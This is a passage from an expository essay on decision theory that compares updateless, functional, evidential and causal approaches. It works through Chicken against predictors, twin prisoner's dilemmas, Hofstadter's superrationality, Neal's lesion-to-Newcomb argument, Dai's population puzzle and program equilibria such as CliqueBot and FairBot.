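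This removes the incentive to be greedy and is much less destructive than always refusing. But if the other person sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they will still get nothing about one time in six. Dai has said that he doesn't know how to turn this reasoning into a general decision theory.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent who commits early may also have failed to think of something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor are driving towards each other. He decides first whether to swerve, and she sees his choice before making hers. He predicts her perfectly and keeps going only if he expects her to swerve in response. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 to Alice if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. He will swerve if her policy is to keep going whatever he does, so Alice adopts that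 policy.

He keeps going anyway. Alice had thought this was impossible, and it now occurs to her that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict. A "closed-minded" updateless agent sticks to her policy and crashes. An "open-minded" one asks what probability, p, she should have given to such drivers at the outset, and compares the policies again:

Keep going: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

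Swerve if he keeps going: −1

Not swerving is the better policy only if p is below about 18%. So Alice swerves if she decides that p should have been 30%, but keeps going and crashes if she decides that it should have been 10%. By then she can be sure that he won't swerve, since an ordinary predictor would already have swerved. But she revised her prior because she thought of a new possibility, and she still doesn't update it on what she sees him do.

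Open-mindedness makes an agent less dynamically consistent. Alice may abandon a plan that was best by her original prior, and she may change her mind again if something else occurs to her. At each point, she considers the policies that fit what she has already done and follows the one she now thinks she should have committed to at the start. A closed-minded agent departs from her plan only if she discovers that it requires something impossible.

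Other people can exploit an open-minded agent. An ordinary predictor who knows that Alice would settle on 30% can deliberately keep going, so that the new possibility occurs to her and she swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have made him swerve and got 1. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that no rule can always be both immune to such exploitation and best by the revised prior, and it favours the latter. That seems reasonable, because immunity would require Alice to ignore drivers she now considers likely enough to be worth avoiding.

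She still needs a method for setting the revised prior. A popular proposal is to assign some probability to the new possibility and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same. But discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, in which case the ratios should change. Soto accepts that open-mindedness may help an agent choose which commitments to make, but he doesn't think it removes the conflict between learning and commitment.

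### Values that depend on who one is

So far, the agent's values have stayed the same while her beliefs changed. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai points out that selfish values may change too as an agent learns who she is. Suppose someone who cares only about her own pleasure is about to be copied. One of the two resulting people will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the agent thinks she is equally likely to become either person, so she values the first option at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second at 0.5 × 2 = 1. She therefore wants whoever chooses to give the other person two units. But once the person choosing knows who she is, she prefers the one unit for herself.

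Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent values its own perceptions. The second starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Both refuse to pay a counterfactual mugger, and both would want to change their own values if they could. The third has fixed values that include a detailed description of a particular individual. It is consistent, because learning which person it is doesn't change whom it cares about. An updateless agent therefore doesn't have to value all its copies equally, but how much it values each of them has to stay the same whatever it observes.

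People aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One of Dai's readers suggested that a person could care about herself by using a pointer instead, just as an address in a computer's memory picks out the right data as long as it is used on the same computer. But after the copying, the same pointer picks out a different person in each copy's brain, and the copies' interests diverge.

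Dai sees several ways for a selfish human to respond and doesn't know which is right. She could freeze her present values, which would make her consistent from now on. She could decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake and return to her earlier values, but if she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she could keep her values and accept the inconsistency.

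If selfish values change in this way, some of the inconsistency that updateless theorists complain about resembles the impatient saver's. A selfish person who refuses to pay the mugger may have stopped caring about the version of herself who would have received the $10,000. Defenders of CDT and EDT can then say that the inconsistency comes from a change in what she wants. An updateless theorist can reply that the agent, in her own terms, has wanted the same thing throughout, pleasure or money for herself, and that only her beliefs about who she is have changed.

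## Cooperating with an exact copy

The choice of prior matters only to an agent who learns something before she acts. The other complaint about CDT, which arises even without such learning, comes from a prisoner's dilemma in which both players reason in exactly the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and wants only to win as much as possible. Both know they will reach their decisions by the same reasoning.

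| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Each gets $1,000,000 | Agent gets $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | Each gets $1,000 |

The agent cannot affect what her twin does, so if she is a causal decision theorist, she thinks her twin is equally likely to cooperate whether she cooperates or defects. By the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way and also defects. Each gets $1,000, but each would have got $1,000,000 if both had cooperated.

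### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He imagined that each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and that a prisoner who leaves it earns her partner $1,000,000. The table shows the resulting payoffs. Three facts describe a prisoner's situation. She can take $1,000 or leave it. She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now will affect whether she gets it. And she will get it if and only if her partner leaves his $1,000.

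The first two facts are also true of someone facing Newcomb's problem. Only the third is different, because there the million depends on a prediction that she will leave the $1,000. Lewis removes this difference by arguing that the million only has to depend on some process from which a person could have predicted her choice. Nobody has to make a forecast, and the process doesn't have to come before her choice, as long as she can't affect it. One such process is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person with the same choice to make, such as her fellow prisoner. Both prisoners are therefore facing Newcomb's problem.

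If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find the million has the same reason to cooperate with a partner who thinks as she does. Lewis himself would take both boxes and would defect, no matter how alike the partners were or how sure they were of deciding alike. He also thought his proof answered people who distrust all intuitions about Newcomb's problem because it is so unlike real life, since it shows that prisoner's dilemmas, which are common, are Newcomb problems.

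### Superrationality

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in a magazine column of June 1983, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He had asked twenty friends to choose between cooperating and defecting, telling them to maximise their own earnings and not to consult anybody. Each friend made a single choice, which applied to all nineteen other players. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

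Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. The cooperators he quotes didn't share his reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Hofstadter himself argues by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, it will lead every rational player to the same answer. Then either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each, or everyone defects and gets $19 each, so Hofstadter concludes that rational players will cooperate. He calls players "superrational" if they are rational and take into account that the others are superrational too.

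He thinks you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already on your desk in sealed envelopes. Suppose you first work out 507 ÷ 13 as 49, then notice the mistake and change it to 39. You change your opinion of what the other players' envelopes contain, but you don't imagine that your correction changed the figures inside.

A causal decision theorist can accept most of this. She agrees that rational players will all give the same answer, but thinks that answer is to defect. She rejects the further step of choosing whichever answer would be best if everyone gave it. A schoolchild doing long division might win a bigger prize if everyone answered 49, but preferring that answer wouldn't make it correct. Hofstadter can reply that the dilemma is different, because an answer to it is correct if it serves the player well. But the two sides disagree about whether to judge how well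 an answer serves the player by what happens when everyone gives it.

### Three ways to justify cooperating

An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her choice is evidence about her twin's. Let m be the probability that their choices match, and suppose it is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Then

Cooperate: m × $1,000,000

Defect: (1 − m) × $1,001,000 + m × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − m × $1,000,000

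Cooperating is better if 2m × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, so m, the probability that both agents make the same choice, must be above 0.5005. If m is 0.99, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, as in Newcomb's problem. With an exact copy, m is 1 and the payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

Lewis gives a more general condition, which allows the probability of a match to differ between the two acts. The average of the two probabilities must be above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. Players much less alike than twins can therefore meet the condition, but this doesn't establish whether real people are alike enough to do so.

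Under FDT, the agent treats her decision as the output of a function that she and her twin are both computing, rather than as evidence about what her twin will do. If the function returns "cooperate", they both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, but if it returns "defect", they both defect and she gets $1,000.

In Dai's theory, the agent reaches the same result by tracing the logical consequences of her program's output, which extend to any equivalent program. So she can count on cooperation from a twin who runs the same code, or one whose independently written code gives the same answers. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also allows for a twin whose code agrees with hers only on some inputs, which is enough if the dilemma is one of them.

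All three theories recommend cooperating with an exact copy. They can disagree when someone else's choice correlates with the agent's but not because of shared reasoning, since EDT takes the correlation into account whatever its cause.

### Calculators, twins and lesions

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems subjunctively depend on a function if both are computing it. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Even if the calculators differ in design, both will show 7336 if they work properly, so anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. The link doesn't require a shared history, since calculators made by humans and aliens who had invented arithmetic independently would also agree.

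Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her note depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence creates neither kind of dependence. Suppose her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink.

FDT treats a twin differently from a lesion because the twin computes the same function as the agent. When she supposes that the function has a different output, she supposes that he chooses differently too. A lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion affects how much she likes smoking, and so determines which of two decision functions she has. When she imagines her function returning "refrain" instead of "smoke", she is still imagining the same function,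 so the chance that she has the lesion is the same either way, and FDT recommends smoking.

### Supposing something impossible

A function can return only one output for a given input. If the agent's function returns "cooperate", it is impossible for it to return "defect" for the same input, just as it is impossible for 6288 and 1048 to add up to a different number. To compare her options, an FDT agent must therefore suppose something logically impossible and work out what else would be true. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible.

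Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent can avoid supposing something impossible by asking what would happen if she used a different function. But her twin would still be using the original one. To make his choice change along with hers, she has to suppose that the original function behaved like the new one, which is also impossible.

They therefore have the agent choose the act a that maximises

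E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the utility she ends up with, P is her probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The formula resembles the causal one, but she imagines setting the output of her decision function instead of her physical act. The graph has to include logical as well as causal dependence. Researchers have methods for working out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable method for logical dependence. They called finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also conceded that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT was the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning.

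Some defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) regard the problem of reasoning from impossible assumptions as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be a necessary truth. This is a good answer for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it is less helpful for one who is already nearly certain that she will cooperate, as followers of FDT usually should be. She has to suppose the opposite of something she believes to be necessary, which is more like asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false.

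The gap matters least for exact copies. If two machines run the same program on the same input, it is hard to sensibly suppose a different output for only one of them, unless that machine malfunctions. The graph is much harder to draw when the programs are only similar, so *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists a measure of similarity between algorithms as something FDT still needs.

### Is correlation a kind of control?

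Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) defends cooperation without relying on FDT. His agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. We can add that the two are too far apart for light from either to reach the other before they choose.

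Suppose each system has a whiteboard. Whatever the first system writes on its board will also appear on its copy's board. It can get its copy to dance or press a button by doing so itself. It could not make the two boards differ, even if somebody offered it $10 million to do so. Carlsmith concludes that the system controls what its copy does in the sense that matters for deciding, and that it would be crazy to defect.

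Carlsmith extends this to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the system chooses on Friday. On Monday there was already a fact about what the system would do when it received Friday's inputs. If somebody locked away a third copy on Monday and ran it on those inputs after the choice, it would make the same choice. Carlsmith doesn't think the system changes the past, since the fact was never one way and then another. But in a deterministic world people can't change the future in that sense either, and they still decide what to do.

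Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, makes a similar argument about a man who meets his double in a symmetrical, deterministic universe. When the man throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird. Leslie concedes that the man doesn't cause the second throw, but says the man can ensure it by throwing his own stone. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and considers it as good as causation for getting things done.

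A causal decision theorist can reply that the two throws match because they have a common cause, and that matching effects don't control each other. Leslie mentions two auctions at which lamb fetches the same price because supply and demand are the same at both, yet neither auction controls the other. Leslie also accepts that quasi-causation works in both directions. This would make it an odd kind of control, since the double would control the man as much as the man controls the double.

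Carlsmith's whiteboards show that a copy differs from an ordinary effect of a common cause. Someone with the lesion could break the link between the lesion and smoking by tossing a coin to decide whether to smoke. The AI system can't break the link with its copy this way, because the copy will use the same procedure and get the same result. So the correlation between their choices persists however hard the system thinks about it. A causal decision theorist can accept this, and agree that the system's choice is perfect evidence of its copy's choice, but still deny that such evidence is a reason to act.

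Leslie attacks the dominance argument more directly. Suppose you play the dilemma against an actor who watches you and almost always imitates you. In the payoff table, you still do $1,000 better by defecting, whichever choice he makes. Yet everyone agrees that you should cooperate, because your choice causes his. So the table alone doesn't justify defecting. The argument also needs the premise that only causal dependence between the players would make a difference, and Leslie denies this.

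Carlsmith also argues that CDT evaluates acts using amounts the agent doesn't expect to receive. If she is 99% sure that her twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. But she knows that if she cooperates, her twin will too, and she will get $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which this kind of calculation is fatal. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the man's choice perfectly, but the man can buy, for $1, a coin whose result even Death can't predict. He has a 50% chance of survival if he uses the coin and is certain to die if he doesn't. But under CDT he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he thinks one of the cities would give him at least a 50% chance anyway, and he keeps his dollar. This is hard to defend as making the best of a bad situation, because he agrees that he would probably be better off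 if he learned he had bought the coin. A causal decision theorist has to say that this would only be good news, and not a reason to buy the coin.

### What to hold fixed in a deterministic world

The causal reply requires the agent to suppose that she acted differently while holding fixed everything she can't affect. Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that she can't always do this. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together settle what she will do, and she can't affect either. If she supposes a different act, she has to let one of them vary.

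Suppose she lets the laws vary. Her colleagues ask whether a well-supported deterministic theory is true, and she can lower her arm for yes or raise it for no. If the theory is true and she is going to lower her arm, then the theory is false in any history where the past is the same but she raises it, so raising it would have been the right answer. CDT can therefore recommend raising her arm even though she is confident that the theory is true. A similar problem arises if she lets the past vary instead and the question is about the past.

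Schwarz considers versions of CDT that specify what would result from an intervention on the agent's arm without describing a whole history in which she moves it. These versions give the right answer, but it bothers him that the outcomes they describe are either incomplete or contradictory. CDT may therefore have a problem with impossible suppositions too.

The June 2026 critic of FDT denies this. On the critic's view, CDT doesn't hold the initial conditions fixed, so it never has to suppose that they determine one act while the agent performs another. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz also thinks the philosopher Cian Dorr makes a strong case that, in a deterministic world, the past would have been different if we had acted differently.

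This is a problem for a causal decision theorist who wants to defect against Carlsmith's copy. If the supposed difference in the past comes before the copying, the copy would also have acted differently, so a theory that judges acts by what would have happened recommends cooperating. To recommend defecting, she needs a reason to put the difference after the copying and in only one of the systems. She could argue that we should change as little of history as possible, but a difference in only one system would contradict the stipulation that the systems are identical and receive identical inputs.

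In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares agrees with Carlsmith that the copies should cooperate but denies that either controls the other. He thinks their shared algorithm governs them both. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which he co-wrote, had argued that you control your twin's algorithm because it is the same as yours. Carlsmith found Soares's description coherent and wasn't attached to either one, and the difference between them doesn't affect what to choose.

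Soares also objects to the four-cell table because, if the twins are certain to match, the cells in which only one of them defects aren't possibilities. Of the other two, mutual cooperation is better. A causal decision theorist knows that the mismatched cells won't occur, but she includes them because they represent what she thinks would have happened if she had chosen differently. Soares's objection therefore persuades only someone who already rejects her way of supposing an act.

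### Twins who learn different things

None of these arguments for cooperating requires updatelessness, because the twins observe nothing before choosing and a policy is therefore just a single act.

A causal decision theorist who defects isn't being dynamically inconsistent either. If she could bind herself in advance without affecting her twin, she wouldn't commit to cooperating, because that would cost her $1,000. She would want to commit only if this also made her twin cooperate, for example if she committed just before being copied.

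Policies start to matter when the twins can learn different things. Suppose each twin privately tosses a fair coin before choosing. As in Lewis's version, a twin who cooperates gives the other $1,000,000, and one who defects takes a bonus for herself. But the bonus is now $1,000 after heads and $600,000 after tails. If both twins follow the same policy, each can expect

| Policy | Expected winnings by the prior |
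|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate only after heads | $800,000 |
| Cooperate only after tails | $500,500 |
| Always defect | $300,500 |

Now suppose the agent tosses tails and follows EDT or an updateful version of FDT. She expects her twin to do the same as her if he also tossed tails, but there is only a 50% chance that he did. If she cooperates, she therefore expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 more from him, but she gives up the $600,000 bonus, so she defects. After heads she would have cooperated, since the bonus is only $1,000. Both twins therefore follow the second policy in the table, and each expects $200,000 less than if they had always cooperated.

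Under her prior, cooperating after tails has an expected cost of 0.5 × $600,000 = $300,000 and an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, because she and her twin are equally likely to toss tails. Once she has seen tails, she is certain of the cost but not of the gain. An updateless agent still uses the prior, and cooperates if she also regards her policy as linked to her twin's. An agent who follows updateless CDT defects after both heads and tails, because her policy doesn't cause her twin's.

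This disagreement requires both private information and a bonus after tails of between $500,000 and $1,000,000. With the original bonus of $1,000, an agent who updates cooperates whether she tosses heads or tails. If both twins saw the same coin, each would know what the other had seen, and the disagreement would disappear.

Another of Hofstadter's puzzles shows why an agent may need to choose her responses to all possible observations together. In the "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire writes to twenty rational people and offers $1 billion to anyone who replies, if nobody else does. If they all reason alike and have no way to differ, either everyone replies or nobody does, so nobody wins. Hofstadter suggests that each of them roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it lands on one chosen number, say 7. The chance that exactly one person replies is then about 38%, so each has a 1.9% chance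 of winning.

Suppose the agent rolls a 3. She can't win unless she replies, so a causal decision theorist sees no reason to stay silent. An agent who treats her choice as shared with everyone else who rolled a 3, but who also updates on her roll, reaches the same conclusion. If everyone who rolled a 3 replies, she wins as long as none of the other nineteen people rolled a 3 or a 7, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. But before anyone rolls, a policy of replying on both numbers gives each person only a 1.35% chance of winning. The same reasoning applies to the other losing numbers, and if everyone follows it, almost everyone replies and the prize is almost certainly lost.

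Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. An updateless agent stays silent on a 3 even if she never made that decision, because the best policy covering all twenty numbers includes silence on a 3. As with Dai's two numbered copies, she can't evaluate her answer to one number in isolation, because replying on a 7 is a good idea only if the policy is to stay silent on the others. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, and say this makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

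## Reasoners who are similar but not identical

Hardly anyone will ever face an exact copy of herself, so the twin argument matters more widely only if it also covers partners and predictors who resemble the agent only in some respects. An evidential decision theorist can easily extend it to them because she needs only a correlation between their choices and hers, but a follower of FDT needs their behaviour to depend on the same function as her own. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this requirement is too demanding.

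### Predictors who don't model the agent

A predictor can beat chance without knowing how the agent reasons. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, and that the predictor bases her forecast on where the agent comes from. She might also rely on how the agent has acted before, or paint the transparent box in a colour the agent finds hard to resist. She doesn't run the agent's algorithm, or anything like it, in any of these cases. FDT therefore seems to treat her forecast as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion, and to recommend taking both boxes. But the intuition in favour of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

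Abram Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing against such predictors. This is consistent but gives up much of what attracted people to FDT. Defenders could instead insist that the forecast subjunctively depends on the agent's choice. MacAskill replies that nobody can check this without an account of what would be different if the agent's algorithm had a different output. He also doubts that any account will give the answers FDT's defenders want. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he tries to imagine a world in which a true sum is false, he imagines one without atoms.

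The example of the Scots is weaker than it looks, though. A Scottish agent who knows how the predictor works already knows what it predicted. She learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes too. EDT and CDT disagree only if the agent is unsure which of her traits the predictor used or what those traits indicate.

### Sharp boundaries

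Suppose that a physical process, such as a lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because the process doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision. Now suppose that the process affects the box only through another person, who examines the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because somebody is predicting the agent's choice. He finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much. The intermediary might also only half understand what she is doing, or the process itself might gradually become more complicated until it amounts to a predictor. Somewhere in such a series of cases, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

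A defender of FDT can deny that the intermediary matters, because someone who looks for a lesion and fills the boxes according to a rule isn't modelling the agent's reasoning any more than the lesion is.

The gradual series is harder to dismiss, but a sudden reversal isn't always a problem. An evidential decision theorist switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy rises past 50.05%, where the two acts are worth almost the same. FDT could switch in the same harmless way if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, but if it is all or nothing, a tiny change in the process could alter the value of taking one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars. FDT still lacks the measure of similarity between algorithms that it would need to avoid this.

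### Two calculators

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines two calculators and argues that nothing inside either one settles whether they run the same algorithm. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reports its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

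MacAskill argues that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret its outputs, so FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and two under another. Most philosophical theories of when a physical process carries out a computation allow a single process to carry out a great many at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, she would have to suppose that her choice determined what happened there too.

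One reply is that the relation between the two displays doesn't depend on how we interpret them. Anyone who knows how both calculators work can infer one display from the other, and if the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. This answers the calculator example, but FDT also has to distinguish dependence on a shared computation from all other correlations, and MacAskill expects that distinction to be indeterminate in the same way.

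An evidential decision theorist doesn't need to make this separation. She asks how likely her partner is to cooperate if she does, and never has to decide whether they run the same algorithm. But she needs something like the tickle defence to avoid concluding that she should give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

Demski replied that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He added that EDT also has problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about what it will do. If the program is certain that it won't perform an act, the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero and leaves the value of that act undefined.

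The calculator example is only a weak objection to cooperation between exact copies. If two machines have the same parts and run the same code, any reasonable interpretation of one applies to the other. The objection is stronger when the machines differ, and those are also the cases where FDT's defenders most need a precise account.

### From a lesion to a predictor in four steps

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (August 2026), the statistician Radford Neal uses the case of the statistical predictor to argue for CDT. The paper starts with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke, and reaches Newcomb's problem through two intermediate cases. Anyone who would smoke but take one box has to say at which step the right answer changes.

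In the original case, the lesion makes people want to smoke. In Neal's next case, everybody wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. The tickle defence no longer works, because the agent has no special urge that she could notice. Refraining is good news about her health, so EDT seems to recommend it. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than people she considers irrational. It would be strange for that person to try to protect herself by making choices she considered irrational.

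He also thinks EDT would have the agent pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. This would follow if only evidential decision theorists paid for the test. Paying would then be as good a sign of health as refraining, and once she knew the result, smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion.

The third case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. She fills all the opaque boxes if most of the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Suppose the agent knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, thinks these equally likely and sees herself as typical. Then there is an 80% chance that most people would choose as she does. By the EDT formula:

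One box: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

Both boxes: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

EDT therefore recommends one box. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal observes that the two-boxers end up richer even though they expect to be poor and the one-boxers expect to be rich. An evidential decision theorist can answer that this compares only people within one population. If half of all populations contained 80% one-boxers and half contained 20%, the one-boxers would average $800,000 across all populations and the two-boxers $201,000.

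The last step is Newcomb's problem itself, with a predictor who sorts people into categories and makes a forecast for each. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Call these groups A and B. The predictor always forecasts one box for members of B. For members of A, she forecasts one box at random 13.9% of the time. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is more than accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. With the usual prizes, the average winnings are

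| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each group. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them belong to group B, and taking one box doesn't move anybody into it.

Neal argues that in a realistic case, many obscure causes would link the agent's choice to the forecast, perhaps including her genes, her religion and the books she has read. If she knew exactly what these causes were, she would take both boxes, whatever they turned out to be, so she should also take both boxes without knowing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of reasoning. Before the agent learns about the causes, her choice is evidence about what is in the box, and afterwards it isn't, so he sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations.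 Neal's argument won't persuade someone who accepts that. It is a stronger challenge to people who take one box because it seems obvious, but would smoke even if the lesion affected their decision rule.

They are also awkward for FDT. Neal thinks a follower of FDT should smoke in both versions of the lesion case, because it doesn't matter to her what other users of her decision function do. Against a predictor who uses categories, she might take both boxes too. But then she averages $231,000, just like a causal decision theorist, and the argument from riches counts against both. Or she might take one box on the grounds that the forecast reflects the choices of earlier participants whose decision functions resembled hers, but Neal finds this extravagant.

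Neal thinks a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious. The agent then can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely and wants the real participant to win as much as possible. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, so under CDT it is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. If Neal is right, CDT and FDT both recommend taking one box against a simulator. They would disagree only about predictors whose models of the agent were too good to count as statistical but not good enough to be conscious.

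This last argument relies on a disputed view of consciousness. It also doesn't apply to the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, because each of them wants money only for herself. According to causal reasoning, defecting gains the agent $1,000 whichever twin she is. FDT and CDT therefore still disagree about exact copies.

### Strangers in a prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs from the twin case, Lewis's condition requires the players' choices to match only slightly more often than chance. EDT can therefore recommend cooperating with someone who barely resembles the agent.

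Neal calculates how little the agent would have to know about other people for this to hold. Suppose she knows as much about them as if she had watched 100 people choose and seen half cooperate. Her own choice is one more observation, so cooperating raises her estimate of the chance that the next person will cooperate from 50% to about 50.5%, and defecting lowers it to about 49.5%. That difference of about one percentage point is worth about $9,900 to her, and cooperating costs her only $1,000. EDT recommends cooperating until her knowledge is equivalent to having watched about 1,000 people.

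So an evidential decision theorist would cooperate with a stranger from the same town simply because she knew little about the town. But if people from the town meet in random pairs, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, and the defectors end up $1,000 richer on average.

Wei Dai describes a similar puzzle in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most members of a population follow UDT or timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and a few follow CDT. They play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, and no one can tell which theory their opponent follows. The CDT followers do better, and Dai asks what this implies.

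He doesn't specify payoffs, but those from the twin case will do. Suppose the followers of UDT all cooperate and make up a share c of a large population. The average winnings are

Cooperator: c × $1,000,000

Defector: c × $1,001,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Share who cooperate | Cooperators average | Defectors average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
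| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Defectors always get $1,000 more than cooperators. The cooperators still have a reason to cooperate, because if they all defected, everyone would get $1,000. Cooperating is better for them than all defecting as long as they make up more than 0.1% of the population.

In a small population, the gap can be much larger. Dai calls his puzzle "2TDT-1CDT", which suggests a group of two cooperators and one causal decision theorist. If two of the three meet at random, a cooperator who plays has an even chance of meeting the other cooperator and averages $500,000. The causal decision theorist always meets a cooperator and gets $1,001,000.

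This seems to be a fair problem, since the payoffs depend only on what the players do, and one in which FDT does worse than a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't find such a case. A defender of FDT can reply that the players don't face the same problem. A cooperator's choice settles what many of her possible partners will do, while the lone defector's choice doesn't settle what any of his will do. If the cooperators adopted his theory, he and they would all get $1,000.

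The reply is correct, but it limits the claim that cooperating theories win. A group that shares such a theory does better than the same group would under CDT, but its members don't necessarily do better than the people they play against. The defectors' advantage would also make CDT spread in any population where people copied their richer neighbours, even though everyone would become poorer as it spread.

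### Programs that can read each other

The cooperators in Dai's puzzle would do better if they could recognise defectors. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a kind of game that makes this possible. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes it, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an act. The programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

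A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who submit CliqueBot therefore get $1,000,000 each. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither has a reason to switch, because the opposing CliqueBot would defect against any other program and the player who switched would get at most $1,000.

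CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in the code prevents cooperation. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), two FairBots reason about each other's behaviour rather than syntax, so they don't have to be copies to cooperate.

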